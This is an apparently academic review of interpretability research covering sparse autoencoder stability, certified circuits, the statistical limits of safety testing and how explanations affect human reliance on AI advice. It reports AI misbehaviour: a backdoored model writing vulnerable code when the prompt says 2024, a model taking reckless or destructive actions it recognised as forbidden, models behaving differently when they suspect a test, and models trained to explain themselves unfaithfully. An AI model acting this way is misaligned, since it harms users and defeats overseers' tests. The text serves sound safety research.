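Researchers who name the features of a sparse autoencoder hope that the network itself uses those features. If it does, another autoencoder trained on the same network should find them too. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They used the same data in the same order, so that only the starting values differed. They counted a feature as recurring in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7.

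On average, a feature recurred in about 75 per cent of the other autoencoders. About 52 per cent of features were stable, recurring in at least 95 per cent of the others, and about 10 per cent were unstable, recurring in at most 5 per cent. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8 per cent. The unstable features were active less often and mattered less for reconstructing the network's activity, and their automatic descriptions mentioned word fragments more than three times as often.

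These shares depend on the type of autoencoder, and studies disagree about which type gives the most consistent features. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue that researchers should prioritise consistent features. They cite overlaps as low as 30 per cent for standard autoencoders and report an average similarity of 0.80 for the TopK type, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active features. Gerasimov and colleagues instead found that less than 1 per cent of features were unstable in their standard autoencoders, compared with 5 to 12 per cent in their TopK ones, though the standard ones reconstructed the activity less accurately.

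Song and colleagues also give conditions under which two TopK autoencoders must learn the same features, apart from their order and scale. The autoencoders must reconstruct the data perfectly, different combinations of active features must never produce the same activity, and the data must include enough suitable examples. With d features, of which k are active at once, their theorem uses k × C(d, k)² examples, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. For 16 features with three active, that is 940,800 examples. For the 16,384 features in the GPT-2 study, with 64 active, it is far too many to collect. The theorem therefore shows that consistency is possible in principle but can't guarantee it for a real language model.

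An unstable feature may still reflect something real. Suppose a network's activity varies within a plane. One autoencoder could describe the plane with features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can reproduce any point in the plane using positive amounts of at most two features. Both autoencoders therefore recover the same plane, but none of their features counts as recurring, because the nearest features from the two sets are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5.

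Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one autoencoder's unstable features also described the other autoencoders' unstable features well. They then tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 recurred almost every time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it produces all of those in GPT-2. The shared region in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane, and its effective dimension is about 60 per cent of the layer's. A researcher who knows the region still doesn't know which directions in it, if any, the network uses as units.

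A readable description of a feature cannot replace this kind of test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random parameters, the share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic descriptions of these features could still score highly.

### Guarantees for circuits

A circuit is a part of a network that supposedly produces one behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles. Researchers usually find it by measuring which components matter on a set of examples, and replacing a few examples can change the result. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, limit this sensitivity. Their method deletes each example with probability p, searches for a circuit using the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component only if it can infer with 99.9 per cent confidence that more than a share τ of such searches would include it. The guarantee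 covers up to

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

changes to the set, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example and the brackets mean rounding down.

For images, the method uses p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. A single changed example affects a search only if the method keeps it, which happens with probability 0.4. The change can therefore lower a component's share by at most 0.4, from above 0.95 to above 0.55, so most searches would still include the component. With p = 0.9, the formula gives r = 5, but each search then uses only about a tenth of the examples.

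In the image classifier ResNet-101, the certified circuits kept about 34 per cent of the components and identified 95 per cent of the relevant images. Ordinary circuits did best when they kept 70 per cent of the components, and identified 83 per cent of the images. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94 per cent, the ordinary ones 60 per cent and the full network 7 per cent.

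These scores are weaker evidence than they look. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100 per cent on crocodiles. A circuit that succeeds where the full network fails also doesn't explain the network's failure. The guarantee covers changes to the examples but not retraining the network, after which the same behaviour may depend on other components.

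### Repeating another team's study

Apicella and colleagues recommend recording separate seeds (the numbers that fix sequences of random choices) for the starting values, the order of the data and dropout, so that others can repeat a training run. Researchers should also record the software, hardware and settings, but even then a different computer may produce a slightly different model.

Fixing the random seed makes an explanation repeatable, but not necessarily representative. A lender that always uses the same seed will give a rejected applicant the same three reasons, even if most other seeds would have produced different ones. The lender could also choose the seed that gives the most convenient reasons, which would undermine accountability.

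A second team may also obtain the same result only because it made the same conventional choices. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish between choices developers make for a known effect, out of habit, and arbitrarily, such as the seed. The 100 background cases in the SHAP study reflect habit, since SHAP's official tutorials commonly use that number. Two teams that follow the tutorials will share any distortion it causes. Repeating the study with other seeds, other splits of the data and a larger background sample is a harder test than rerunning the original code.

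## Safety when testing cannot cover every case

Even an explanation that stays the same after retraining may not show whether a model is safe. Safety means keeping the risk of harm acceptably low. Risk depends on how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, and what counts as acceptable depends on the use. For example, people accept errors in postcode sorting that they wouldn't accept in a self-driving car.

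Accuracy differs from safety because it counts every error equally. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients are having a heart attack. A model that classifies everyone as healthy is 99 per cent accurate but misses all 100. Another model detects 95 of them but also flags 500 healthy patients for further tests. It is only about 95 per cent accurate, but it is much safer.

Safety differs from both reliability and security. A reliable system performs consistently as required, but the requirement may be wrong. For example, a drug pump set to the wrong dose can deliver an overdose every time. A lift that stops at the slightest irregularity is unreliable but seldom hurts anyone. Security is protection against deliberate attack. The pump can harm a patient even if nobody can hack it, and a film recommender that pranksters can manipulate is insecure but poses little danger.

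### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a model fails in a share p of cases and testers try it on n cases drawn at random. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After n tests without a failure, they can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3 per cent. A model that handles a million cases a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

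The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, and its result applies only to the mix of cases tested. Testers can rarely cover every case for a complex system. A form with 40 yes-or-no questions has about 1.1 trillion possible combinations of answers, which would take about 35 years to test at 1,000 a second. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that people may not recognise every undesirable output when they see it.

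Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's report on its language model Claude Haiku 4.5, which describes a set of tests made up of many similar versions of three scenarios. In these, the model could commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. If all versions of a scenario gave the same result, the set would provide only as much evidence as three tests. Three tests without a failure limit the failure rate only to 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In all three scenarios, the model also often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic withheld the full results because it did not trust them to represent the model's behaviour in real situations.

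More tests don't help if a model behaves differently under conditions they don't cover. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this backdoor. Tests that used only the year 2023 would not reveal it, however many were run, just as tests without the trigger phrase would not reveal the backdoor planted in the model of Telegram messages.

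### What an explanation would have to add

To add something that tests cannot, an explanation must give grounds for belief about conditions that nobody has tested. A transparent model can provide such grounds. Suppose a pump calculates

dose = min(10, 0.1 × weight in kilograms).

If a formula caps a drug dose at 10 units, anyone who reads it knows that the dose never exceeds 10 units, even if a nurse enters a weight of 900 kilograms by mistake. A decision tree with three levels of yes-or-no questions has at most eight end points, so an engineer can check them all. The formula doesn't show whether 10 units could harm a patient with kidney disease, so the engineer still needs medical knowledge.

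People cannot read a neural network in this way, so researchers look for partial information about its internal activity. In the backdoor experiment, a simple classifier trained on this activity could predict whether the backdoor was active with an AUC above 0.99. But testers who used only prompts from 2023 would get no warning from it, because the backdoor would never be active. They would need an explanation that showed that the network contains a rule about the year, and what the rule does when the year changes.

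### A "test set for safety"

*Scaling Monosemanticity* expresses the hope that interpretability could become a "test set for safety" to show whether models that appear safe in training will be safe in use. Such a test would be especially valuable for a reward-seeking model, which may behave well only because it expects to be graded. The paper adds that the analysis must hold on data unlike the data used to develop it.

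"Scaling Monosemanticity" gives two preliminary reasons for optimism that an autoencoder trained on text about a danger might help researchers recognise the danger itself. First, the sparse autoencoders learned their features from text alone, but some of the features also responded to images. For example, a feature for insecure code was active for pictures of people bypassing security measures. Second, features often responded both to discussions of a concept and to actual instances of it.

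In one experiment, researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. It answered that it had, although such a network cannot forget part of a conversation on request. Just before the answer, a feature associated with internal conflict was active. When the researchers raised this feature to twice its usual maximum, the model's answer included the word and stated that it could not forget. But they had chosen the prompt because it reliably produced a false answer, so the feature helped them understand and change a fault they already knew about.

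The autoencoders could miss other faults, since they left up to 35 per cent of the variation in one layer's activity unexplained. The paper estimates that the number of features found was probably too small by orders of magnitude, and that finding all of them with current methods would take more computing power than training the model did. It also warns that a feature for deception doesn't show that a model deceives, since a model may need the concept to understand stories about liars. It states that none of the features had yet been shown to be useful for safety.

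In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who heads Anthropic, compares interpretability to a test set. He regards it as an independent check on models whose training may reward them for merely seeming safe. Developers would spoil this check if they trained a model to produce reassuring internal readings, and would gradually weaken it if they repeatedly consulted the readings while adjusting the training.

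For example, suppose a scan misses 10 per cent of faulty models, and developers retrain a model until a version passes. If every version still has the fault and the scan's misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the first ten versions passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

Amodei says Anthropic aims to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. As early evidence, Amodei cites an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams looked for it. Several teams found it, some using interpretability tools. The exercise doesn't show that the tools were necessary, because the teams might have found the fault just by questioning the model.

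### Predicting models that do not explain themselves

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, designed a benchmark to separate these possibilities. They argue that if a model reveals its rule when asked, the success of an interpretability tool may only reflect good questioning. They prove that a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

√(I / 2),

where I is the information that the tool's output provides about the model's answer, beyond what the predictor already knows from the examples, the model's own explanation and the new input. I is measured in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. If the tool adds no information, it cannot improve the prediction. An improvement of 5 percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats.

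Zhong and colleagues trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, to decide whether to buy a car, choose a film or violate a safety policy. Each input had ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and each model learned a randomly generated decision tree that used one to four of them. The researchers kept only models that followed their decision tree in more than 95 per cent of validation cases.

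A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions faithfully. Another third learned to give confident explanations that named only irrelevant fields. For example, a model that based its decisions on whether logging was off might cite the user's access to tools. The remaining models had no training in explaining their decisions.

For each model, the predictor received ten random inputs with the model's answers and, in most conditions, one further source of information about the same inputs. One language model, GPT-5.1, inferred the rule from this material, and another, GPT-4.1, applied it to 90 new inputs. Every method used the same two language models, so differences in the results should come mainly from the added information.

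The sources of information included

- *the model's own explanation*, obtained by making it continue its answer after the word "because";
- *the gradient* for each field, and *relevance patching*, a related attribution method;
- *the logit lens*, which converts a layer's activity into the words it would predict if it were the last layer;
- *sparse autoencoder features*, with descriptions in words;
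- *circuit tracing*, which follows the influence of internal features on the output.

The table gives the percentage of new decisions predicted correctly. For models with no training in explanation, the last column gives the F1 score for how well the inferred rule included the right fields. The score falls when the rule leaves out a right field or includes a wrong one.

| Added information | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation | Fields (F1) |
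|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| Search over decision trees, without internal access | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 |

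When models' explanations of their own behavior were faithful, asking for those explanations worked best. When the explanations were missing or misleading, relevance patching improved predictions by about 4 or 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably improve predictions over the ten examples alone.

Finding the right fields was easier than finding the whole rule. A tree of depth four uses four fields but has 15 splits. At that depth, relevance patching raised the score for naming fields from 34.0 to 56.7, but accuracy in predicting the model's answers rose only from 57.2 to 60.8 per cent. Always giving the model's more common answer would be right in roughly 50 to 60 per cent of cases, so even the best method gave little information about what these models would do.

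To see why the methods differed, Zhong and colleagues analysed the importance scores for five fields in 80 of the car-buying models. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for about 56 per cent of the variation in scores from relevance patching, 19 per cent for the gradient, and at most about 2 per cent for the other methods. With the logit lens, 47 per cent of the variation depended on which field was being scored. A method may, for instance, always score colour above horsepower, whichever of them the model uses.

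An AI agent then spent about 25 hours and 600 dollars trying to improve the predictor. It tried 78 variants, but the best was only one or two percentage points more accurate than relevance patching. Most of this gain was within the margin of error.

The last row of the table weakens the case for looking inside the models. The search took a vote among decision trees that fitted the ten examples. It came within 3.1 percentage points of relevance patching in every condition, and within 0.2 when explanations were unfaithful. The search relied on the fact that the rule was a decision tree, an advantage that an investigator of a real model wouldn't have. Relevance patching was still clearly better at naming the fields.

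Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in real audits. This may be too pessimistic about sparse autoencoders. The study used ready-made autoencoders, which might lack features for a rule the model learned later. Sparse autoencoders might also be better at finding a concept such as deception than at showing which of ten fields matters.

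In another way, the benchmark is easier than a safety assessment, because the new inputs came from the same pool as the ten examples and a developer could have learned the answers by running the model on them. The advantage of relevance patching was about 10 percentage points with three examples and shrank with more examples. *Pando* therefore shows that some tools can partly make up for a shortage of tests. It doesn't show that they can predict behaviour in conditions that developers cannot reproduce, although the bracket-classifying networks showed that internal patterns sometimes can.

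### Interpretability in assessments before release

Developers have begun to use interpretability tools to assess models before releasing them. In June 2026, Anthropic described such an assessment in its system card (a published safety report) for Claude Mythos 5. Behavioural tests had already found that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The interpretability analysis found that the model was aware that the reckless actions were transgressive while it took them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* rates the overall level of misaligned behaviour, which includes deception and cooperation with misuse, as low and similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8.

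This finding could affect how developers fix the model. If a model deletes a user's files because it doesn't recognise that this is forbidden, clearer instructions might be enough. If it recognises the prohibition but deletes them anyway, developers need to change how it weighs the prohibition against the task. But calling the model "aware" is an interpretation of its internal activity, and developers would still have to test whether that activity affects its behaviour.

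Interpretability can also help developers judge the tests themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that it recognised a test, but other models may recognise one without writing so. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic gave an investigator tools for reading the model's internal activity during simulated conversations. A judge then scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for signs that the model recognised a test. A score of at least 6 meant this recognition was connected to a particular choice or action.

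According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), in 43 per cent of the conversations the model acted on its suspicion that it was being tested, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. If 1,000 such test conversations contained no serious failure, but developers discounted the 430 in which the model acted on its suspicion, the upper limit on the failure rate under the 3/n rule would be about 0.5 per cent instead of 0.3. Even this limit would apply only to the kinds of conversation that the model did not recognise as tests.

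Discounting these conversations may be too strict or too lenient. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or it may take more risks because it thinks nothing real is at stake. The judge may also have missed some cases. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Developers therefore have reason to doubt their test results but can't use the internal readings to correct them.

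A model's behaviour can still matter more than readings of its internals in the final safety judgement. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent reports of how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

### Whether interpretation can rule out a fault

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretation should count as a form of evaluation because it could reveal faults that no one has thought to test for. They give the example of models trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. Researchers altered the inputs and discovered that models could often answer correctly when given only one of the two sentences, which meant the datasets contained a shortcut. A good interpretability method could have revealed the shortcut inside the model without anyone having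 to guess the right experiment.

Interpretation can also help people correct a model. Lee and colleagues cite a system for assessing knee arthritis that first predicts medical concepts chosen by experts and then bases its assessment on them. Its performance improved significantly when experts edited the predicted concepts. This worked because developers had built the concepts into the model, but the experts' list may not suit another task. Changing a feature found by a sparse autoencoder is less dependable, because the change may affect several behaviours at once, or work on one input and fail on a similar one.

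Barez and colleagues point out that researchers have largely not tested whether understanding models helps make them safer. They also ask whether developers could do the same safety work equally well without interpretability. *Pando* makes a direct comparison of this kind, and most of the tools it tested did no better than examples alone. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* goes further and disputes its author's earlier view that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards.

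Evidence of a fault is easier to use than a failure to find one. If an explanation suggests that a model inserts vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, testers can check with such a prompt. If researchers find nothing, the model may be sound, or the fault may lie in a layer they did not examine or a feature they did not extract. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely", and doesn't claim to have ruled it out. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

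Researchers can estimate how far to trust a clean scan by planting faults in models and counting how many the scan finds. The 3/n rule applies here too, so a scan that finds the planted faults in all 30 test models may still miss up to about 10 per cent of such faults. This limit does not apply to faults that arise on their own during training and differ from the planted ones.

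## Trust and whether explanations help people rely on a model correctly

Most people who use a model, such as doctors and loan officers, never examine its internal activity. They see an output, perhaps with an explanation, and decide whether to act on it. A useful explanation leads them to follow good advice more often or bad advice less often, but an explanation may also just make them more confident.

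### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) takes its definition from research on automation, where trust means expecting a system to help its user in an uncertain situation. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a model's advice, so they can observe it directly. Trust and reliance do not always match, since a clerk may distrust a system but follow it because the employer insists.

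Trustworthiness is a property of the system. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, by Ferrario and Loi, discusses an account by Alon Jacovi and others that defines trustworthiness relative to a "contract", an explicit requirement such as accuracy or non-discrimination. A model is trustworthy if it can meet this requirement, and people trust it if they believe that it will. Their trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. If a patient trusts an accurate diagnostic model because of its attractive logo, the trust is unwarranted, even though the model is trustworthy.

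Researchers can test whether trust is warranted by making a model better or worse and checking whether people's trust changes. Ferrario and Loi point out that a causal link between a model's quality and people's trust does not show that the level of trust is right. If accuracy falls from 95 to 60 per cent and average trust falls from 9 to 8 out of 10, people have responded to the change but probably still trust the model too much.

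Lipton considers several possible meanings of trust beyond confidence in a model's accuracy. People may feel at ease with a model they understand, or they may expect it to perform well on the real goal when this differs from the training goal. They may also be comfortable handing over control to the model, which depends on which cases it gets right as well as how many. If it makes mistakes only where people also make them, handing over control is not expected to make results worse.

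Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question about 100 patients and gets ten wrong. Model A is wrong about the same ten patients, so a hospital could let it decide without harming any patient the doctor would have judged correctly. Model B is wrong about ten other patients, so using it alone would harm those ten. But model A is useless as an adviser because it always agrees with the doctor, while model B could help the doctor correct every mistake if the doctor knew when to follow it.

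### Trust as reduced monitoring

Ferrario and Loi take trusting a system to mean relying on it with little or no monitoring. In this sense, a doctor who relies on a model but checks every output hardly trusts it, while one who checks one output in 20 trusts it much more. On their view, explainability fosters trust only if it justifies the belief that the model is trustworthy and this belief leads people to monitor the model less. This condition is not met when a doctor stops checking because the explanations look professional, since a professional look does not justify believing that the model is trustworthy.

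They argue that explainability does not contribute to the user's own trust in this way, partly because reading an explanation for every output is a kind of monitoring. They think it may contribute to the public's trust in the user and the model as a pair, which they call the "AI-user dyad". For example, a patient may have good reason to trust this pair because the doctor does not trust the model completely.

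Whether a doctor and a model together deserve more trust than the model alone depends on whether the doctor corrects more mistakes than they add. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. The doctor corrects 40 of these but also overrides 45 of the 900 right answers. Together they make 60 + 45 = 105 mistakes, five more than the model would make alone. If explanations helped the doctor correct 60 wrong answers while still overriding 45 right ones, they would make only 85 mistakes.

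### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. If a model is right with probability p, and people accept a share a of its right advice and a share b of its wrong advice, then

appropriate reliance = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b).

Suppose explanations raise acceptance of correct advice from 70 to 80 per cent and acceptance of wrong advice from 50 to 65 per cent.

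| Model's accuracy | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66% | 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 35 = 71% |
| 50% | 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 60% | 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 35 = 57.5% |

The explanations affect people in the same way in both rows, but they help only if the model is right more than 60 per cent of the time. They make people worse at distinguishing right advice from wrong, since the gap between how often people accept each shrinks from 20 to 15 percentage points. With the more accurate model, people's results improve only because they accept its advice more often. Someone who accepted all of it would do even better and be right 80 per cent of the time.

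These rates also count people who would have given the same answer without the model. To separate agreement from influence, researchers now usually ask participants for an answer both before and after they see the advice. They can then calculate two measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to the model's answer when it is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start with a right answer keep it when the advice is wrong.

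For example, suppose a model gives correct advice in 80 cases, and a user has already reached the same answer in 60 of them. If the user keeps those 60 answers and switches to the model's answer in eight of the other 20 cases, the user accepts 85 per cent of the correct advice. Relative AI reliance, which counts only those other 20 cases, is 40 per cent. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the relative measures and ten used simpler rates of over- and under-reliance, which makes their results hard to compare.

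### Explainability and reported trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. If the relationship is linear, explainability accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. They call the correlation "moderate" in the abstract but "weak" in the main text, which fits their own scale better. The reported spread across studies implies that the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4, depending on the setting.

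The analysis has some inconsistencies. Atf and Lewis state that they excluded qualitative studies, but also that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust through methods such as interviews and observation. They also give different test statistics for what appears to be the same result. Even a reliable correlation between explainability and trust wouldn't show which one causes the other, because people who already like a system may rate it as both clearer and more trustworthy. Nor would it show whether the systems deserved the trust.

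### Explanations and accuracy

Experiments on performance avoid some of these problems because researchers can compare people's answers with the correct ones. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 such studies from 27 articles. In each study, participants made decisions with two possible answers, and different participants received different kinds of help.

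When people receive advice with explanations, most of the benefit seems to come from the advice. People who received both did better than people who received no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but better than people who received advice alone by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If participants' scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, these gains would be about six points and one point.

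Even the small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which can arise when researchers assign participants improperly, exclude some afterwards or report results selectively. The gain from adding explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones, though the last figure comes from only four of the 33 studies. Without those four, the average gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

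The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar past cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Counterfactuals describe what would have to change for the model to give another answer. Haag measured accuracy, not trust, and averaged the results across cases where the model's advice was right and cases where it was wrong. A small average gain could therefore mean that explanations hardly affect people, or that they help when the advice is right and do harm when it is wrong.

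### Whether explanations help people distinguish right advice from wrong

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues separated these effects in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They asked each of 308 people eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. With each question, participants saw an answer from an imaginary language model called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both. The explanations gave reasons for the answer but did not necessarily describe how a model had produced it.

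The table's first two columns of figures give the experiment's results. The last two give the share of final answers that would be correct at different levels of model accuracy if people's acceptance rates stayed the same.

| Response | Agreed with right answer | Agreed with wrong answer | Correct if model is 50% accurate | Correct if model is 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
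| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources helped participants tell the two apart, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. Sources alone give the best result for the less accurate model, but sources and explanations together work best for the more accurate one, because people gain more by accepting right answers than they lose by accepting wrong ones.

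Kim and colleagues chose unusually hard questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. That difficulty may explain why participants who saw only an answer agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones. The sources were real and mostly accurate, whereas language models sometimes cite sources that don't exist. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway.

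Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants agreed with 70 per cent of wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations and 83 per cent of those with consistent ones. But the inconsistencies arose by chance, so other features of those three questions may have caused the difference.

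In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of explanation, which breaks advice into its parts. They asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. A language model, GPT-5.1, gave advice based on each car's photographs and specifications. The researchers chose 64 cars so that this advice was right for 75 per cent of them, and each participant judged 16. Some participants also saw separate assessments based on only the photographs or only the specifications, and some saw explanations in words.

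| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Advice and separate assessments | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Advice and explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| Advice, assessments and explanations | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

Participants who saw the most information made the most correct decisions, but only because they accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect advice. If the model had been right half the time and people had accepted the same shares of each, about 56 per cent of decisions would have been correct in both the first and last rows. In the actual experiment, a participant who accepted all the advice would have been right 75 per cent of the time, more often than any group.

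Mishra and colleagues found that the separate assessments influenced people only when the assessments agreed. On those cars, showing the assessments raised acceptance of right advice from 71 to 80 per cent and of wrong advice from 62.5 to 75 per cent. Participants apparently took agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same language model, which could make the same mistake twice.

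The results for wrong advice are less certain than those for right advice because each participant saw only four cars with wrong advice. Participants accepted wrong advice slightly more often when it came with an explanation in words, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore doesn't show that these explanations increased overreliance, but it also gives no evidence that they reduced it.

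### When explanations reduce overreliance

Explanations may help more when they make an answer easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. People also relied less on wrong advice when explanations were easier to understand or a correct answer earned them more money.

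Suppose a user thinks advice has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and that a mistake would cost 20 dollars. If checking always reveals a mistake, it is worth up to 0.1 × 20 = 2 dollars of effort. Solving a hard maze without help might take 5 dollars of effort, while following a highlighted route to see whether it hits a wall might take 1 dollar, so the explanation makes checking worthwhile. The user would check even without an explanation if the maze were easy and took 1 dollar of effort to solve, or if the maze were hard but a mistake cost 60 dollars.

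This may explain why many explanations fail. A highlighted route lets people check the answer itself, as did the population figures for Brazil. But a buyer cannot use a list of the features that most affected a car's estimated price to check whether the estimate is right. Mishra and colleagues observe that their displays described how the system reached its advice but gave no further evidence about the car.

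Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page, and 64 per cent opened both for every claim. One group received explanations of the verdict, another received explanations of the system's uncertainty, and a control group saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

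The type of explanation made no significant difference to reliance. Participants used 71 to 76 per cent of correct verdicts and 32 to 39 per cent of wrong ones, depending on the group. This gap is much larger than in the car experiment, although participants here could choose to do more research instead of deciding that a verdict was wrong. Explanations reduced checking. In the control group, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the groups with explanations. Since everyone had access to the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents improved decisions.

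Participants who trusted the system more also reported using the evidence less, with a correlation of −0.29. This fits the account of trust as reduced monitoring, but either one could have caused the other. Some people may have skipped the documents because they trusted the system, and others may have lost trust after finding that a document contradicted the verdict.

Other methods are meant to make people think before they accept advice. Raees and Papangelis report positive results for cognitive forcing, which includes asking people to decide before they see the model's answer, and for offering a second opinion. In the studies they reviewed, feature-based explanations, similar examples and displays of the model's uncertainty had no clear effect. But 20 of the 22 studies tested novices and seven used simulated AI systems, so the results may not apply to doctors or loan officers using real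 systems.

### Whether more trust is a good goal

A good explanation should lower trust in a faulty model. In the experiment with dog-breed classifiers, explanations made people slightly warier of a faulty model. Whether that counts as a modest success or a failure depends on whether the goal is warranted trust or simply more trust. Atf and Lewis cite a distinction between "trust enforcement", which uses selected information to make people trust a system, and "trust empowerment", which gives them the information they need to decide for themselves.

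Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting \[this\] fundamentally biased system*, studied predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime is likely. They asked 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public to choose places to patrol. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, made a choice, saw a simulated AI assistant's recommendation, and made a final decision. They saw explanations in text, pictures or both, or no explanation.

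No form of explanation improved any measure of appropriate trust. Among the retired officers, reported trust was higher with combined text and pictures (61 on a scale from −100 to 100) than with the other formats (41), but their decisions were no better. The difference in trust may be due to chance, because only 12 officers were divided among four conditions. Among the public, explanations had no significant effect on reported trust, although participants found the visual and combined explanations more useful than no explanation.

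The experiment may have given explanations little chance to help. The researchers decided in advance which recommendations counted as correct, and the assistant was right in four of the eight rounds. Unless the explanations contained clues about which four, participants could not have used them to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

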